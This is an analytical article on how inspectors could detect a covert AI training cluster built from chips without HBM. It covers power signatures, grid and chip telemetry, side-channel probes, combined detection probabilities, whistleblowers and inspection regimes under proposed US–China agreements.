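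*EasyRider* (2026) gives an example of 50,000 chips that draw 35 MW while calculating and 7 MW while communicating. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) offers a simple way to scale the swing to other clusters:

swing per chip = (maximum power − idle power) ÷ efficiency of the power supply

An H100 draws at most 700 watts and idles at about 100, so at 90% efficiency its load swings by 667 watts. The 24,000 H100s in the reference run would swing by about 16 MW. If the 600-watt GDDR cards also idle at 100 watts, 64,000 of them would swing by about 36 MW. The more efficient Max-Q cards would swing by about 16 MW, the same as the H100s.

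These are upper estimates, because developers try to overlap communication with calculation. But that overlap may be harder to achieve on graphics cards. Where eight of them share one network link, exchanges take much longer, so the pauses could be easier to see.

Inference should produce a different electrical load from training. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) states that inference doesn't create similar patterns. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) makes a weaker claim, that fewer servers may work in step during inference, which makes the fluctuations smaller. The weaker claim seems safer for SRAM chips, since thousands of them may have to work together on every answer.

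Grid operators have already recorded a computing rhythm from outside a site. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) reports that the American utility Dominion found a cycle of about 0.4 per second in a year of grid measurements, which it had first mistaken for a stability problem. But a recorder at the grid connection measures the whole site's load at once and can't always show why it changed, so a small training job could be hard to pick out in a building full of other work.

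### What grid protection hides

Large swings in load can damage generators and disturb other customers, so operators have reason to smooth them. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that Southern Company, another American utility, limits swings to 10 MW when they repeat between 0.1 and 5 times per second. A 36 MW swing with pauses a fifth of the time has a main component of about 13 MW, by the usual formula for a repeating on-off load. An unsmoothed GDDR cluster might therefore exceed the utility's limit.

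Choukse and colleagues compare three remedies:

- Software can give the chips filler calculations during pauses, which slowed the main job by less than 5% in their tests.
- Nvidia's GB200 chips can hold their power above a set floor, which increased energy use by 10.5% in a simulation with the floor at 90% of maximum.
- Batteries or capacitors in each rack can charge during the pauses and discharge during the calculations, without wasting much energy.

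Smoothing can hide training's power pulses very well. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that filler calculations completely removed the pulses from a large cluster's power use, with less than a 3% effect on performance. *EasyRider* describes rack equipment that turns a sudden 80% drop in power use into a gradual change over tens of seconds.

A strong rhythm is therefore good evidence of training, but a steady load is only weak evidence against it. Smoothing isn't suspicious in itself, since the utility may require it. Inspectors could learn more by measuring closer to the chips. Energy storage in a rack hides the power swings from the utility but not from a probe between the storage and the chip. Filler calculations make training harder to detect this way because they change the chip's own power use, but the chips still exchange gradients over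 the network.

If training is spread over several declared sites, their swings should move together. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, look for this in the readings that substations already take every second. Their index measures how much of the variation at N substations follows a single pattern. When every pair of sites has the same correlation ρ, it equals:

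index = (1 + (N − 1)ρ) ÷ N

Three unrelated sites would score 0.33, while three with a correlation of 0.8 would score 0.87. The method also identifies the substations involved. So far the researchers have tested it only on a simulated grid, and smoothing at each site would weaken it.

### Can software recognize training?

Inspectors could also train a classifier, a program that learns from examples to tell kinds of work apart. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained one on 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip. It used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second, and separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy.

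This is the best evidence for HBM-free hardware, because three of the nine chips tested were GDDR cards (the RTX 4050, 5080 and 5090). A classifier trained only on data from the other eight chips made no mistakes on the 5090, which has the same processor as the RTX PRO 6000 in the reference cluster. But a classifier trained on data from a single consumer card was often wrong more than half the time on data-center chips, so a classifier needs examples from varied hardware. The tests included no wafer-scale, LPDDR or small SRAM chips.

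Rahman and Tajdari also disguised training in 20 general ways. The classifier detected between 43% and 87% of training under the hardest disguises when it had not seen them before. It detected at least 99.6% of training jobs that used several chips, which is the more relevant result for a large cluster, although the largest test used only eight chips.

False alarms would be a problem at full scale. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of 30-second samples of other work as training. Across 64,000 cards, that would be more than 5 million false alarms a day. Inspectors would have to look for many cards that appeared to be training at the same time, and ignore isolated alarms.

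The readings also come through software that the owner controls. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) explores timing and memory tests that could still be informative when inspectors trust neither the chip nor the computer around it. Inspectors could also measure the electricity directly.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, a chip with HBM. They recorded 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work in five-second samples, and their classifier reached 97% accuracy on models it wasn't trained on. It still detected at least 99% of the training in three of four disguised cases. In the fourth, a form of LoRA mixed with inference, it detected only 48% to 88%, but adding a rule to detect the parameter update raised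 that to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

The update is recognizable because the chip's power dips briefly while it mostly waits for memory. The length of the dip probably depends on the kind of memory. Reading the full memory once takes about 24 milliseconds on an H100, 54 milliseconds on the RTX PRO 6000 and 3 microseconds on a Groq 3. The dip should last longer on GDDR cards like the RTX PRO 6000 and could almost disappear on SRAM chips like the Groq 3. In a wafer-scale system with external memory, the update may not happen on the wafer.

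Training can also be detected without examples of it. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026), Kimpson recorded the current of an H200 during permitted work and built a detector that flags any current unlike those recordings. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of training samples. In a continuous test, it found all 188 periods of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

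This could suit unusual HBM-free chips particularly well, because inspectors could make the recordings on the site's own hardware. It may work better on Groq 3 chips than on most. Nvidia says software plans every transfer between them in advance, down to the clock cycle, so the same program should produce very similar signals each time.

However, the recordings have to be complete and free of training. When Kimpson left out the idle chip, the detector raised alarms almost constantly during idle periods, which at least made the mistake obvious. When the recordings contained some training, the detector could miss hidden training with no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would need to control what the chips ran during recording, then test the detector on known training runs. The experiment also used one chip and a very small model of 168 million parameters, so a busy site with dozens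 of models would be a much harder test.

### What access would inspectors need?

The measurements closest to the chips are the most informative, but they also need the most cooperation.

| Measurement | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Substation readings, about one a second | The utility's records, and a way to check them |
| Fast recorder at the site's grid connection | Permission from the utility or owner, but no entry to the computer halls |
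| Power logs from each rack | The owner's records, and occasional checks with a separate meter |
| Traffic meters around groups of chips | Entry to the site, a full map of its cables, and protection against new or altered ones |
| Readings from the chips | Software on every server, and hardware that stops the owner from changing the results |
| Current probes | Repeated access to the servers, and protection for the probes and their data |

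Existing rack logs may record power too infrequently to show short training cycles. In the 100 MW cluster described above, the power supplies averaged their readings over one second, and the operator saved a value every few seconds. With a reading every three seconds, inspectors couldn't reliably identify a cycle shorter than six seconds, so they would miss a 2.5-second cycle like Dominion's. They might still see the reference run's 10-second cycle.

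Probes wouldn't have to cover every chip. If at least a tenth of the cards were training, putting probes on 30 cards chosen at random would give a 96% chance of covering at least one that was training. The owner could avoid training on cards with probes, so inspectors would have to move the probes without notice or hide which ones were active.

Physical security may be harder than the measurement. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, assumes continuous monitoring of who enters a data center, which devices they touch and how inspectors' equipment is connected. It argues that totals for training and inference are too coarse for many agreements, because they can't show which model a site is running or for what purpose. It proposes instead that network devices record a fingerprint of all traffic, so that inspectors could later ask the owner to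 reproduce random parts of the traffic in a secure room. That would be useful for a broad agreement, but it is more than a verifier needs to find a large training run.

Baker and colleagues propose a check that falls between the two. Secure computers would repeat samples of the declared work to confirm that the owner had described it correctly. Inspectors would then add up the computing that all the declared work should have needed and subtract it from the total implied by power meters, giving a material balance for computation. This could work with any kind of memory, but inspectors would first have to measure how much power each HBM-free chip uses for each kind of work. Baker and colleagues also note that much of the necessary equipment doesn't exist yet.

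## How likely are the layers together to catch the cluster?

Together, the layers would probably catch the reference cluster if its builder couldn't tamper with the records, but they could easily miss it if the government behind it also controlled the foundry, customs and grid records. In the worked example below, the chance of detection is 89% with accurate records and 58% with falsified ones. Nobody appears to have measured these chances for a real cluster, so the inputs are guesses. Calculations without a named source are illustrative.

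### Combining separate chances

Suppose each layer has its own chance p of detecting the cluster, and a failure in one layer makes failure in another no more likely. The cluster then escapes only if every layer misses it:

chance of detection = 1 − ∏(1 − p)

The symbol ∏ means "multiply together for all layers". If five layers have detection chances of 20%, 40%, 20%, 60% and 30%, the chance that all of them miss is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.7, or about 11%, so the chance of detection is about 89%. Several mediocre layers together can therefore be much more likely to catch the cluster than the best one alone, which in this example has a 60% chance.

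The formula also shows how much losing HBM records raises the cluster's chance of escape. Removing a layer multiplies that chance by 1 ÷ (1 − p), where p is the layer's chance of exposing the cluster. If HBM records would have a 60% chance of exposing it, losing them raises the chance of escape from about 4% to 11%. If they would have a 20% chance, perhaps because the builder had stockpiled memory before the agreement, the chance of escape rises only from 9% to 11%.

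### When one government controls the records

The formula overstates the chance of detection when several layers share a weakness. For example, checks on foundry, customs and electricity records might always catch the cluster when the records are accurate and never when they are false. If there is a 50% chance that one government has falsified all three sets of records, each check has a 50% chance of success. The formula gives a combined chance of 88%, but the true figure is 50%, because the checks succeed or fail together.

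The table applies this to the five layers above, assuming that a government can falsify every record on its territory but can't stop foreign satellites or silence everyone who knows about the cluster.

| Layer | Chance with honest records | Chance with falsified records |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry and design records | 20% | 0% |
| Chip registry | 40% | 0% |
| Network purchases | 20% | 0% |
| Buildings and electricity | 60% | 40%, from satellites alone |
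| Whistleblowers and intelligence | 30% | 30% |
| At least one layer | 89% | 58% |

A verifier who thought there was a 50% chance that the records were falsified would expect to detect the cluster 74% of the time. Adding more records of the same kind could not raise that above 79%, even if unfalsified records always revealed the cluster. The 50% estimate is probably too low for the case that matters most, because a government that has decided to build a secret cluster has a strong reason to falsify its records.

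Comparing records that different governments hold guards against one government altering its own. A Chinese cluster of Nvidia cards would leave traces at Nvidia in the United States and in TSMC's test logs in Taiwan, which Beijing can't alter. An American cluster would probably contain transceivers from Chinese factories, and Washington can't alter the customer list of a Chinese supplier such as Innolight. The hardest cluster to catch would be one whose chips, cards and optics all come from the country that built it. China is closer to building one than the United States is, though with older and slower processors.

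### Sixty-six false alarms

A verifier also has to work out which alarms are real. Suppose a test catches 95% of hidden clusters and wrongly flags 5% of other sites. Inspectors apply it to 1,325 large data centers, the top of the 2023 estimate given earlier, and exactly one contains the prohibited cluster:

false alarms = 1,324 × 0.05 ≈ 66

The test flags about 67 sites, and each has only a 1.4% chance of being the cluster. Inspectors would get almost the same list if nobody were cheating.

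Further evidence shortens it quickly. The table assumes that each extra test is as accurate as the original one and makes its mistakes independently.

| Positive tests required | False alarms left | Chance of flagging the real cluster | Chance that a flagged site is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 66 | 95% | 1.4% |
| Two | 3 | 90% | 21% |
| Three | 0.2 | 86% | 84% |

The tests have to make different mistakes. A bitcoin mine can look like an AI data center from above, and it also draws steady power, so electricity records might confirm the satellite's error. If 60% of the false alarms passed a second test, 40 would remain, and a flagged site would still have only about a 2% chance of being real. Checking for purchases of fast transceivers would be a better second test for mines, because mining chips hardly need to communicate with each other.

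Requiring two positive tests matters most when inspections are scarce. If one positive test were enough to flag a site, and a treaty allowed 20 inspections a year, inspectors picking at random from the 67 flagged sites would have a 28% chance of visiting the real cluster. Requiring two would let them visit every flagged site and raise that chance to 90%.

The formula for combining layers counts any single alarm as a detection, so the verifier would have to follow up every alarm. If each of five layers wrongly flags 5% of sites, 23% of sites, or about 300, will have at least one false alarm. Ten teams each visiting two sites a week would need 15 weeks to check them all, nearly the length of the reference run. So the 89% chance of detection is realistic only if the verifier can follow up hundreds of leads. A verifier with fewer inspectors would have to ignore some weak alarms and accept a higher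 chance of missing the cluster.

### How removing HBM changes each layer

The next table compares each type of hardware with H100s. "Weaker" means that the layer is less likely to reveal the cluster.

| Layer | GDDR | LPDDR | SRAM | Bonded DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM records | Weaker: no stacks to count | Weaker: no stacks to count | Weaker: no stacks to count | Weaker: no stacks to count |
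| Advanced packaging | Weaker: ordinary packaging is enough | Weaker: ordinary packaging is enough | Weaker: no stacks to attach | Little effect: bonding is also a specialized step |
| Wafer and design records | Weaker: a gaming card uses the same die | Stronger: more wafers and few lawful products | Stronger: more wafers and few lawful products | Little effect: the design would still need masks |
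| Chip registry | Weaker: many small owners and some exemptions | Weaker: export rules exempt some slower chips | Little effect: fast chips with few sellers | Little effect: the rules test speed |
| Network purchases | Uncertain: could be far smaller or larger | Probably stronger: more chips to connect | Stronger for small chips, weaker for wafer-scale ones | Probably little effect |
| Buildings and electricity | Stronger: 1.3 to 2.3 times the power | Stronger: about 3 times the power | Stronger: 1.7 to 1.9 times the power | Probably little effect: the heat still has to escape |
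| Measurements at known sites | Little effect: classifiers have worked on GDDR cards | Probably little effect, but untested | Weaker: lawful serving also needs heavy traffic | Probably little effect, but untested |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Slightly stronger: more servers to install | Slightly stronger: more servers to install | Little effect | Little effect |

Clusters built from GDDR cards are the most worrying case because the cards are already on sale in large numbers. Almost every supply-chain record is weaker evidence for these clusters, although the building is easier to find. Detection then depends heavily on the size of the site, which doesn't help with smaller training runs.

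A cluster built with SRAM chips would be easier for the verifier to catch than its lack of HBM suggests, because the builder would have to get tens of thousands of chips, or almost 2,000 whole wafers, from one of very few companies. The bonded-DRAM column is the least certain because it is based on reasoning about how such chips would be made rather than on any test.

Current shortages may help with the wafer row. CNAS (2026), a Washington research group, quotes the head of TSMC as saying that wafer supply, not electricity, is the bottleneck. When customers are competing for wafers, a foundry has more reason to ask who is placing a large new order, which makes an unusual customer easier to notice. The missing wafers would still be far too few to show up in world totals.

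### What people can add

Baker and colleagues propose six layers. Three depend on equipment inside or attached to the chips, so they help little when the verifier doesn't know the chips exist. The other three (whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence) can work at an undeclared site, whatever type of memory its chips use.

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many accomplices a project has and how loyal they are. A simple model shows how much both matter. If n people know what the cluster is for, and each has an independent chance q of reporting it, then:

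chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 200 people each have a 1% chance of reporting the cluster, the chance that at least one of them does is 87%. With 50 people, it is 39%. With 200 people who each have only a 0.1% chance, because the government chose them carefully or they fear for their families, it is 18%. The number of people includes only those who understand the violation, which probably means the engineers who train the model and not the technicians who install the cards.

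Interviews let inspectors compare people's accounts and look for contradictions. They work only if some accomplices can't lie convincingly. Baker and colleagues say better lie detection might help, but warn that governments could abuse it.

Intelligence agencies can recruit sources or intercept communications without the other side's permission. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends that they develop ways to monitor AI computing unilaterally. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will make technical spying cheap and fill the world with false information, so that human sources become more important. The article makes a case for the agency's own profession, but its argument fits this problem well because a human source can report what a building is for.

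Secret intelligence is hard to use openly. Baker and colleagues note that third parties find it harder to verify, and an intelligence agency may not want to reveal its source. Short-notice inspections, often called challenge inspections, can avoid this problem. The agency tells inspectors where to look, and what they find becomes evidence that every party can examine. If the government refuses entry, the treaty can define that as a violation, and Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can already presume the worst from a refusal.

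The notice before an inspection must be short compared with the time it takes to empty the building. The GDDR cluster has about 8,000 servers. If 100 workers could each remove one every half hour, they would need 40 hours, so two weeks' notice would be useless and a day's notice would probably be short enough. Inspectors would also be suspicious of an empty building with 80 MW of cooling.

Of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six include challenge inspections, five protect whistleblowers, and only four include human intelligence or interviews. Leaving out the human layers seems a mistake when trying to detect a cluster without HBM, since they are among the few layers that switching to another type of memory doesn't weaken.

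### Hidden sites of up to 100,000 H100s

Koopmanschap and Barten, who give the most cautious published judgment, conclude that a verifier can't rule out concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The GDDR reference cluster, at about 33,000, is well within that range.

Their ratings of individual methods show why combining layers may help less than the formula suggests. They rate satellites, aircraft and electricity monitoring as effective at detecting an unconcealed cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. If the builder conceals the cluster, they rate all three as only partly effective at that size and ineffective at 10,000, so one decision weakens three layers at once.

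The judgment is still far from a prediction that such a site would escape detection. On chip tracking, though, Koopmanschap and Barten leave out how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. This probably makes their assessment too hopeful, because falsified records would do the most damage there.

### What Plan A expects to find

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a more optimistic estimate. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, the United States and China agree to control the supply of new AI chips, locate the existing ones and move them to data centers both sides can audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, reports the estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, mostly by recognizing giant data centers and following customer records.

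The project's more detailed estimate is that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that China began diverting chips a year before the deal and that both governments acted competently. The estimate covers how much China could divert at the start, and is little help in judging whether someone would discover the chips later.

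In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so even these small percentages amount to between 200,000 and 2.8 million. That is 6 to 85 times the computing power of the GDDR reference cluster, so Plan A could meet its goal for tracking chips and still miss the cluster completely.

Plan A can tolerate this because it predicts that monitored AI will be far ahead by then. According to Astral Codex Ten, the project calculates that the missing 1.5% would take more than a decade to produce a runaway advance in AI. In a discussion of the plan, a member of the project said that a covert cluster of 100,000 processors would bring little strategic advantage under Plan A, but might matter under a full shutdown, when everyone else had stopped. The same detection rate could therefore be adequate for Plan A but far too low for MIRI's draft treaty, which prohibits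 runs a hundredth the size of the reference run.

### Does the estimate cover chips without HBM?

Plan A's published explanations mostly distinguish AI chips from consumer devices and don't appear to treat HBM-free accelerators as a separate problem. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* gives the price of an H100 as $40,000 and suggests that people can be fairly sure a cheaper device doesn't contain that kind of chip. It also reports the plan's estimate that training one frontier model on consumer hardware would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which no government could organize secretly.

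That is a good argument about phones and laptops, but not necessarily about workstation cards. An RTX PRO 6000 might cost about $8,000 and is half as fast as an H100. A builder could put 64,000 of them in one building without linking home computers. If the 98.5% covers only flagship AI chips, as Epoch AI's counts mostly do, these cards would be in neither the tracked nor the untracked share.

Under the plan, governments would cap sales of consumer hardware or make manufacturers redesign the chips so that they can't train AI if production were on course to reach about twice its current level. Governments would need to apply similar measures to workstation cards much sooner, because the reference run needs only about a quarter of the cards sold in a recent year.

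### Too hopeful or too gloomy?

Smuggling is one reason to think the Plan A range is too hopeful. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips smuggled to China through 2025 made up about 4% of the world total at the time, and even its low estimate is nearly 2%. The comparison is imperfect, since no treaty was in force and some of those chips are probably in data centers that China would declare. But it suggests that keeping diversion below 1.4% would require much better enforcement than the United States has managed so far.

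Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that such a system would still require trust. Each government would have to trust the other's opening declaration, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the rules of evidence, and trust the other side not to use inspections for spying. The objection about declarations is especially strong for HBM-free chips, because outsiders have few independent counts of those chips to compare with a declaration.

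*Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that a verifier must detect violations quickly as well as reliably, and that several days could be too slow once countries have large stocks of computers ready to misuse. The reference run allows more time, but still not much. If a verifier has a 90% chance of finding a site within a year, and the chance is the same every day, it has only a 53% chance of finding it within 120 days. The months of buying and building before the run are therefore valuable, and a registry that reported missing cards once a year would waste most of them.

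Other critics think the worry about secret projects is exaggerated. One participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion gave espionage a better than 70% chance of exposing a covert project, assuming that the great powers had already begun dismantling their chip industries. Both governments would be afraid of AI by then, so they might not want to try a secret project. Using 70% for the human layer in the earlier example would raise the chance of detection when records are falsified from 58% to 82%, but the 70% is one person's intuition.

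The same critic expects most AI processors to break after about five years, so a covert project that couldn't buy replacements would slowly lose computing power. This would not interrupt a 120-day run. It would also matter less for graphics cards, since the project could still buy replacements on the large lawful market unless the agreement restricted it.

In a reply under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the plan's team gives a more moderate overall estimate, a roughly 10% chance that a covert project would build AI better than top human experts before 2040 without being detected. This doesn't imply a 90% chance of finding the site, because the estimate also reflects the difficulty of making progress on about a thirtieth of the computing power that leading developers had before the deal. The team member puts the chance that the deal collapses or badly weakens by 2040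 at about 50%, and so considers politics a much bigger threat than hidden chips.

### How sure does a verifier need to be?

The answer depends on what the verifier wants from the agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the required level of certainty as a political choice rather than a technical one.

Deterrence needs the least certainty. A government that weighs only the gain from success against the loss from being caught should decide against cheating when:

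chance of detection > gain ÷ (gain + loss)

If the loss equals the gain, a chance of detection above 50% is enough to deter the government, so even the 58% in the example would suffice. If the loss is only half the gain, the chance has to exceed 67%. Stronger penalties can therefore make up for weaker detection, as long as the government believes the other parties would impose them.

Reassuring the other parties is harder, because they want to know how likely a hidden cluster still is after a search finds nothing. Suppose they start with a 20% suspicion that one exists. An unsuccessful search should lower that to about 3% if it had an 89% chance of detecting the cluster, but only to nearly 10% if it had a 58% chance. Getting below 2% would require a detection chance of about 92%, which the five layers in the example don't reach even when nobody has falsified the records.
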